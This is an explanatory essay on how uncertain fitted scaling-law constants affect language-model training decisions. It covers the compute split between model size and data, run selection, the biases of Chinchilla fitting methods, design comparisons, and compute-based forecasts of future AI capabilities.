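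Lee and colleagues use a prior-data fitted network, a transformer trained on artificial scaling curves to predict a distribution for the rest of a curve from its first part. It can then forecast a real curve from its observed points in one pass, without fitting constants. The older Bayesian method, Markov chain Monte Carlo, draws many sets of constants in proportion to their probability. Lee and colleagues say this method works poorly on irregular curves, partly because a suitable prior is hard to write as a formula. Training their network only requires a way to generate example curves.

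The artificial curves come from three families. In the first, the loss falls smoothly. In the second, it falls with one to three breaks in its trend, like the artificial ladder of Mlodozeniec and Frei, which has a break near its lower end. In the third, it falls, rises and falls again, as sometimes happens when a growing network passes through a stage of overfitting its training data. Lee and colleagues report better forecasts and better estimates of uncertainty than earlier methods, especially with few observations.

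But the prior excludes some breaks. In the training examples, if the loss was still falling at the last observed point, no break came later. Lee and colleagues made this choice because almost anything could happen after an unseen break, and allowing for one made the uncertainty too large to be useful. Their intervals therefore assume that a falling trend will continue. The method also works only on curves in one variable, so it doesn't help a developer divide compute between model size and data.

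### Choosing runs to reduce the uncertainty

A developer with compute to spare can also reduce the uncertainty by training more small models. Which extra runs help most depends on the forecast. The table gives the standard error of the forecast at x = 30,000, again using law 1 with the same 70 runs and random errors of 0.02 nats. Compute is in multiples of the smallest run's compute, and the original ladder takes about 1,500.

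| Extra runs | Extra compute | Standard error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.9% |
| Ten at x = 1 | 10 | 1.7% |
| Ten at x = 10 | 100 | 1.8% |
| Ten at x = 100 | 1,000 | 1.5% |
| One at x = 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.4% |

One run at ten times the old maximum compute reduces forecast uncertainty more than ten runs at the old maximum, for the same total compute. Repeating the smallest run gives the most improvement per unit of compute, and mid-sized runs help least. This assumes that the formula is right at every scale, and the smallest models are the most likely to violate that assumption.

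*Spend Less, Fit Better* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of calculation. A different group wrote the *(Mis)Fitting* survey. The paper's method, SL², allows for several separate groups of good fits, called basins. It measures uncertainty as the variance of the forecasts in a target region of large runs, which combines the spread within each basin and the disagreement between basins. SL² estimates how much each possible run would reduce this variance and divides that by the run's compute raised to the power 0.4, a compromise between ignoring compute and counting it in full. It then picks the run with the highest score, adds the result, refits the law and repeats.

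They tested SL² on 65 scaling laws in eight groups of tasks, using completed runs whose results were hidden from the method. They scored the forecasts by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average of the test runs. The table gives the mean over the eight groups at the largest budget, which was 10 per cent of the pool's compute for six groups and 50 per cent for the other two.

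| Runs in the fit | Mean R² |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.34 |
| Cheapest runs first | 0.29 |
| Runs that best determine the constants (D-optimal) | 0.61 |
| Runs that best determine the forecast, from a single fit (V-optimal) | 0.77 |
| SL² | 0.79 |
| All available runs | 0.71 |

Most of the gain comes from choosing runs to improve the forecast instead of to estimate the constants. Allowing for rival fits adds only 0.02 on average at this budget, but it matters more in some cases. For one law relating loss to learning rate and batch size, SL² reached an R² of 0.71 with 5 per cent of the compute, compared with 0.57 for the method that relies on a single fit. Li and colleagues fitted this law from 2,048 starting points to the 12 per cent of runs that used the least compute and found many separate clusters of solutions. Solutions with low error on those runs often had high error on the runs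 that used the most compute.

Fitting all the runs gave worse forecasts than fitting the runs that SL² chose. Li and colleagues attribute this to misspecification. If a formula can't match both ends of a ladder, extra small runs pull the curve away from the large ones. Fitting only the half of each pool that used the least compute gave a mean R² of 0.32, and fitting only the half that used the most gave 0.61. So repeating the smallest run, which looked efficient in the previous table, can make forecasts worse on real ladders. Misspecification can still affect SL², because it calculates its uncertainty from the same formula that it fits. Li and colleagues warn that SL² may be unreliable if performance changes abruptly beyond the range of the small runs and the formula has no term for such a change.

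## Which recommendations survive uncertain constants?

A developer can answer some questions with a fitted scaling law even when its constants are uncertain, because all the plausible values give nearly the same answer. For other questions, a small change in one constant changes the answer a thousandfold.

### Splitting compute between size and data

The best-known use of a scaling law is to split a compute budget between model size and training data. This use is also one of the least sensitive to errors in the constants, because the loss changes very little near the best split. With the refitted constants of Besiroglu and colleagues and Gopher's budget of 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, the best model has about 72 billion parameters and a predicted loss of 1.974. The table gives the result of training a model of a different size with the same compute. The wasted share is the share of the budget that the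 developer could have saved by reaching the same loss at the best split.

| Model size, relative to the best | Extra loss (nats) | Extra loss (%) | Compute wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 0.019 | 1.0 | 48% |
| Half | 0.005 | 0.2 | 16% |
| Two thirds | 0.002 | 0.1 | 6% |
| One and a half times | 0.002 | 0.1 | 6% |
| Twice | 0.005 | 0.2 | 16% |
| Four times | 0.020 | 1.0 | 49% |

A model half the best size has a loss only about a quarter of a per cent higher, but that is equivalent to wasting a sixth of the compute. The two figures differ so much because, at this scale, the reducible loss is only 8 per cent of the total, and cutting that part by 1 per cent takes about 5.6 per cent more compute.

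The cost of a wrong split follows a simple rule. Let w be the natural logarithm of the chosen model size divided by the best one. The slope of the loss is zero at the best split, so a small error raises the loss in proportion to w², by about ½αβw² times the reducible loss. Dividing by the exponent that relates reducible loss to compute, αβ/(α+β), gives

wasted share of compute ≈ ½(α + β)w²

The rule doesn't depend on E, A or B. A and B still determine the best split, but not how much compute a miss wastes. The sum α + β is 0.62 in the original Chinchilla fit, 0.71 in the refit and 0.81 in one of the fits by Czech and colleagues to the same experiments. For a twofold error in model size, the rule gives 15, 17 and 19 per cent wasted compute, respectively.

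A given error in the split wastes the same share of compute at every budget, but the extra loss shrinks as models grow. Under the refit, a model half the best size ends about 0.034 nats above the best loss at 10^19 FLOP and 0.005 nats above it at Gopher's budget. Runs in typical ladders scatter by 0.01 to 0.05 nats. Because loss varies so little near the best split, a wrong split does little harm, but the best one is hard to find by experiment.

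Large errors still waste a lot of compute. At GPT-3's budget, the rule of Kaplan and colleagues gives a model ten times as large as the refitted law does, and following it would have wasted about 80 per cent of the compute. The gain from switching from the Kaplan split to the Chinchilla split varies with compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) derives a formula for this gain and approximates it near 10^23 FLOP by a power law in compute.

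### How robust is the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter?

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, by Rylan Schaeffer, Noam Levi and colleagues, tests the Chinchilla advice by changing its inputs. It starts with a discrepancy in the original paper, where Hoffmann and colleagues listed the number of parameters in each of their 50 models, along with its width, number of layers and other dimensions. For every model, the number of parameters calculated from those dimensions differs from the listed number, by 7.4 per cent on average and by as much as 15.2 per cent. Schaeffer and colleagues found that counting five blocks of attention parameters per layer, instead of the usual four, reproduced the listed number for 44 of the 50 models.

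They then refitted the Chinchilla law with each of the three counts, using Besiroglu and colleagues' code. None of the five constants changed significantly. The best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter, falling by 0.6 to 1.2 for each tenfold increase in compute. This agrees with the rule above, under which a 15 per cent error in model size wastes less than 1 per cent of the compute.

Next they deliberately distorted the parameter counts. Multiplying every model's size by the same number changed A but left α almost alone, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters shifted but still hardly varied with compute. Adding the same number of parameters to every model had a larger effect. As the addition went from minus 40 million to plus 40 million, with the smallest model having only 42 million parameters, α rose from 0.20 to 0.48 while β showed no trend. If β stays at 0.37, the best model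 size grows as C^0.65 when α is 0.20 and as C^0.43 when α is 0.48. Two fits with these exponents that agreed on the best model size at one budget would differ more than fourfold at a budget 1,000 times larger. Leaving out the output layer is an additive error of this kind, and it contributed to the disagreement between Kaplan's advice and Chinchilla's.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that practitioners can rely on the Chinchilla advice. Their tests support this when parameters are miscounted, except when the error is large and additive. However, they changed only the model sizes and kept the same runs, formula and fitting method.

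### The bias in Approach 2

Czech and colleagues showed that Approach 2, one of the three Chinchilla fitting methods, can give the wrong answer even on noise-free losses that follow the Chinchilla formula exactly. Approach 2 fits a parabola to the runs at each compute budget. It is probably the most widely used of the three methods, and Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek and Microsoft have all used it.

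One cause is that the loss curve can be asymmetric, while a parabola is symmetric. At a fixed budget, the rate at which the loss rises depends on α on one side of the best model size and on β on the other. If the exponents differ, the fitted parabola's minimum shifts towards the side where the true loss rises more slowly. The shift is the same at every budget, so the method gets the growth rate of the best model size right but its level wrong. With the published Chinchilla exponents and runs from a sixteenth to sixteen times the best size, the recommended number of tokens at 10^24 FLOP was 5 per cent too low. With one exponent three times the other, it was 23 per cent too low.

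The other cause is where researchers place their runs. They don't know the best model size in advance, so they guess where to centre each group of runs. If the guess is off by the same factor at every budget, the recommendation is off by a constant factor, and a narrow range of sizes makes that error larger. If the guess gets worse as the budget grows, the fitted growth rate is wrong too, and the error increases the further the fit is extrapolated. The largest error with both causes present was about 35 per cent.

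Czech and colleagues recovered the individual runs from a figure in Meta's Llama 3 paper. Their Approach 2 fit gave an exponent of 0.5368 for the growth of training tokens with compute, matching Meta's published 0.537. They then extrapolated to the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that Meta used to train the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters. Approach 2 gave a token count about 60 per cent higher than Approach 3 did, and so a smaller model. They estimate that training this smaller model would waste 6.5 per cent of the compute, or $1.4 million, with a 90 per cent interval from $0.4 million to $2.9 million.

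The two exponents are nearly equal for Llama 3, so the shape of the curve can't explain an error this large. In a simulation with Llama 3's constants, a guess that drifted to three times the best value wasted only 0.2 per cent. The placement of the actual runs did more harm. When Czech and colleagues removed the runs far to one side of the lowest point, and the budgets at which the curve had no clear lowest point, Approaches 2 and 3 gave nearly the same answer.

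Models trained on more than text often have exponents that are further apart. In simulations with published constants at the same budget, Approach 2 wasted 8.0 per cent of the compute for SODA, a model of speech and text, and 10.1 per cent for a mixture-of-experts model trained on several kinds of data.

These percentages compare one fit with another. Nobody trained the alternative Llama 3 model, and Czech and colleagues assume throughout that the Chinchilla formula is correct.

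### Where the two studies disagree

The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest. Both use the five-constant fit as their reference, and Czech and colleagues cite the robustness study as support for the Chinchilla formula. They also find that a 60 per cent error in the number of tokens wastes only 6.5 per cent of the compute, which is the kind of tolerance Schaeffer and colleagues describe. For a text model near the best split, the groups differ mainly about whether a few per cent of compute matters. A developer can recover that compute by refitting the same runs, so there is little reason not to.

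The fits disagree about the best ratio of tokens to parameters. At Gopher's compute budget, the squared-error fit by Czech and colleagues to 217 of the Chinchilla runs implies a model of about 125 billion parameters trained on about 770 billion tokens. That is 6 tokens per parameter instead of 20, and the ratio falls by about a quarter with each tenfold increase in compute. The difference comes from which runs went into the fit and how it weighted their errors, and the robustness study varied neither. The amount of compute wasted by choosing the wrong ratio is much less uncertain than the ratio. Under the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, a developer who trained the 125-billion-parameter model would waste only about 10 per cent of the compute.

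A wrong formula could move the best ratio further. In the Farseer test by Videau and colleagues, the Chinchilla law's error was about 3.5 per cent near the compute-optimal ratio, roughly twice as large as on either side. That variation could easily shift the calculated optimum, because a twofold error in model size changes the loss by only a quarter of a per cent.

### Compute for a target loss

Estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss are far less reliable. The near-optimal fits of Mlodozeniec and Frei differed on this quantity by factors of 14 to 146. The estimate is unreliable because it divides by roughly the fifth or sixth power of the distance between the target loss and the floor, E. If the target lies 0.08 nats above E, an error of 0.03 in E changes that distance by more than a third, and the exponent amplifies the change.

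The table uses three curves with the same loss and slope at Chinchilla's compute, so they would be hard to distinguish using runs of similar size. Their values of E are spaced one standard error of the refit (0.03 nats) apart, and each curve's exponent is set to give the shared slope. The entries give the compute needed, in multiples of 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

| Target loss | E = 1.787 | E = 1.817 | E = 1.847 |
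|---|---|---|---|
| 1.95 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.90 | 29 | 36 | 54 |
| 1.85 | 1,500 | 6,500 | 33 million |

All three curves give similar answers for a modest improvement, differing by less than a factor of two at a loss of 1.90. At a loss of 1.85, the answer depends almost entirely on E.

Leaving E out of the formula makes the estimates look more certain without improving them. Forethought's essay *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) starts from the exponent of about 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found for the whole loss. With that exponent, compute grows as the 20th power of one over the loss, so each halving of the loss takes about a million times more compute. Going from a loss of 3 to 1.9 takes about 9,000 times more compute under this rule and about 3 million times more under the refitted Chinchilla law. Forethought also notes that the Chinchilla curve bends away from a power law, so its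 returns diminish even faster.

A fitted E is also hard to interpret. If it measured the unpredictability of the text, as Hoffmann and colleagues proposed, every network trained on the same text should have the same E. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues, 2026) fitted a separate Chinchilla law for each of five optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's parameters during training. E was 2.11 for AdamW, the usual choice, 1.90 for the newer Muon and 1.80 for Scion. Leaving out one run at a time changed the AdamW value by about 0.03 and the Muon value by about 0.01, far less than the gap between them.

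The choice of formula can matter even more. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* describes its experiments with both a single power law above a floor of 1.042 nats and a sum of two power laws above a floor of 0.106 nats. It reports that the single power law's fitted exponent depends on the assumed floor. Either floor is best treated as an adjustable parameter of the curve, with no meaning of its own outside the fitted range.

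### Ranking two designs

Researchers often fit a scaling law to each of two designs to predict which will be better at full scale. Errors shared by the two fits cancel in the comparison. But two good designs usually have nearly parallel curves, so small errors in the fitted slopes can greatly change the scale at which they cross.

Suppose two designs have the same irreducible loss. In the largest run tested, one has a reducible loss 2 per cent lower, but its exponent is smaller by 0.005. The curves cross at about 57 times that run's compute. If the true difference in exponents is 0.003, they cross at about 840 times that compute. An error of 0.002 in one exponent therefore moves the crossing by a factor of about 15.

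*Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (Xiao, 2024) compares a standard transformer trained on web text with a modified design that did better at small scale. The modified design had a different activation function, wider hidden layers, stronger weight decay and rescaled gradients. Xiao trained five models of each design, with up to 4 × 10^19 FLOP, and fitted a power law with a floor to each set, the same form that OpenAI used for GPT-4. The fitted curves crossed between 4 and 5 × 10^21 FLOP. When Xiao trained larger models, the standard design overtook the modified one between 2 and 3 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a tenth of the predicted compute.

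A developer planning a run of 10^21 FLOP would therefore have picked the worse design. Both forecasts had failed by that scale or failed soon after. The modified design departed from its fitted curve at less than ten times the compute of the largest fitted run, and the standard design at less than thirty times. Xiao calls the method naive and could not explain why the modifications stopped helping.

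Another of Xiao's crossovers came from how the learning rate was set. One series of models used the same rate at every width, and the other lowered it in proportion to the width. The two series had almost identical losses up to a width of 1,024, so curves fitted to those smaller models could not have predicted that the fixed-rate series would fall further and further behind at larger widths.

One way to get steadier comparisons is to let the designs share constants. Volkova and colleagues found that with separate laws the pairs A and α, and B and β, traded off so strongly that comparing exponents between optimisers meant little. They propose fitting all five constants to AdamW and then only two new ones for each rival:

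L = A/(ρ_N N)^α + B/(ρ_D D)^β + E

ρ_N is a multiplier on model size and ρ_D a multiplier on training tokens. A ρ_D of 1.5 means that the optimiser gets as much from a token as AdamW gets from one and a half. Volkova and colleagues report much smaller variation in the constants and lower extrapolation error than with separate fits.

This steadiness follows from the assumed form of the law, though. If one optimiser has the higher value of both multipliers, the law makes it the better choice at every scale. If α and β are also nearly equal, its advantage in compute stays the same at every size for a given number of tokens per parameter. Experiments don't always show this. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) reports that Muon's speed advantage persisted up to models of 1.2 billion parameters but shrank to less than 1.2-fold. With 16 times the Chinchilla number of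 tokens, two other optimisers beat it on a 130-million-parameter model.

Transformer normalisation raises the same difficulty. Lourie and colleagues found that post-norm eventually overtakes pre-norm if each design has its own E, but not if they share one. A good argument for a shared E is that both designs train on the same text and, with unlimited size and data, should learn everything predictable in it. But that limit is far beyond the runs, and separate values of E may describe the curves better over the range in which anyone will train.

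Lourie and colleagues preferred pre-norm based on evidence that doesn't depend on a distant forecast. At each of the two smaller sizes, they tried about 510 random settings for post-norm and 128 for pre-norm, and good settings were still rarer for post-norm. They also checked that models with the same loss had similar benchmark scores regardless of design, so a lower loss indicated a better model. This check works only when the training data stays the same.

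### Forecasts of future AI systems

Some forecasters use fitted constants to estimate when AI will match human abilities. Epoch AI's Direct Approach, published by Barnett and Besiroglu in 2023, uses a scaling law to estimate the compute needed to train a model whose output a trained expert could not reliably tell from a human's over a long passage. Barnett and Besiroglu suggest that this could be an upper bound on the compute needed to automate a task, because a system that imitates a skilled worker well enough can do the work, and there may be easier ways to build one that can.

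Information theory links a model's loss to how well it imitates human text. If E is the true unpredictability of human text, each token of a human-written passage gives an ideal judge, on average, L − E nats of evidence that the model did not write the passage. Moving from even odds to 99 to 1 takes 4.6 nats. With the refitted constants, L − E is 0.157 for the best model at Chinchilla's compute, so the judge needs about 29 tokens.

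To fool an ideal judge for 10,000 tokens, a model would need a reducible loss of 0.00046. Reaching that loss would take about 10^38 FLOP under the refitted law and about 10^41 under the original, unrounded Chinchilla constants. The estimates differ by a factor of about 1,400, even though the correction barely changed the advice on model size. Fooling a human expert would take less compute, because a human is a worse judge, but the estimate would still depend on extending the law over many orders of magnitude. The summary of Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting*, an explainer on Epoch's work, reports that correcting the Chinchilla law made transformative AI arrive earlier in Epoch's model.

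Whether E equals the true unpredictability of the text matters even more here than E's effect on the compute. If the true unpredictability is 0.03 nats below the fitted floor E, which is one standard error, a model that reached the floor exactly would still give the judge 0.03 nats of evidence per token. The judge would identify the model after about 150 tokens, and under that law no amount of compute would prevent it.

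Epoch AI later used this method in an interactive forecast that adds assumptions users can adjust, such as investment growth. Epoch AI describes the results as illustrating what well-informed extrapolation would predict, and cautions that they are not the forecast authors' overall view of when such systems will arrive.

Even a scaling law with perfect constants describes only one combination of architecture, data mixture and training method, and these have been changing quickly. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. He adds that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

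Forecasters usually treat algorithmic improvements as extra compute. Forethought, for example, cites an estimate that these improvements cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year, and argues that they leave the scaling exponent unchanged. If so, one number per year is enough to describe the gain. But the optimiser results above suggest that the gain can depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* fits a separate exponent to each architecture, and when two exponents differ, the saving in compute grows or shrinks with the size of the run.

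Better training data is even harder to include in a scaling law, because changing the text changes the loss that the law predicts. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained combinations of model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. They couldn't compare losses across datasets, so they compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, better data was equivalent to using 12 times the compute, and better models to using 3.7 times. Applying those multipliers to a frontier run would mean extrapolating them more than a millionfold in compute.

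Loss trends can change abruptly. OpenAI has published losses for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out text from the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these losses by release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times faster. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have missed most of the later fall. Release dates alone can't separate the effect of more compute from that of better recipes.

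The loss also does not measure what most of these forecasts are about. It measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to do so. As Kaplan notes, the loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches a model to solve science problems and write code.
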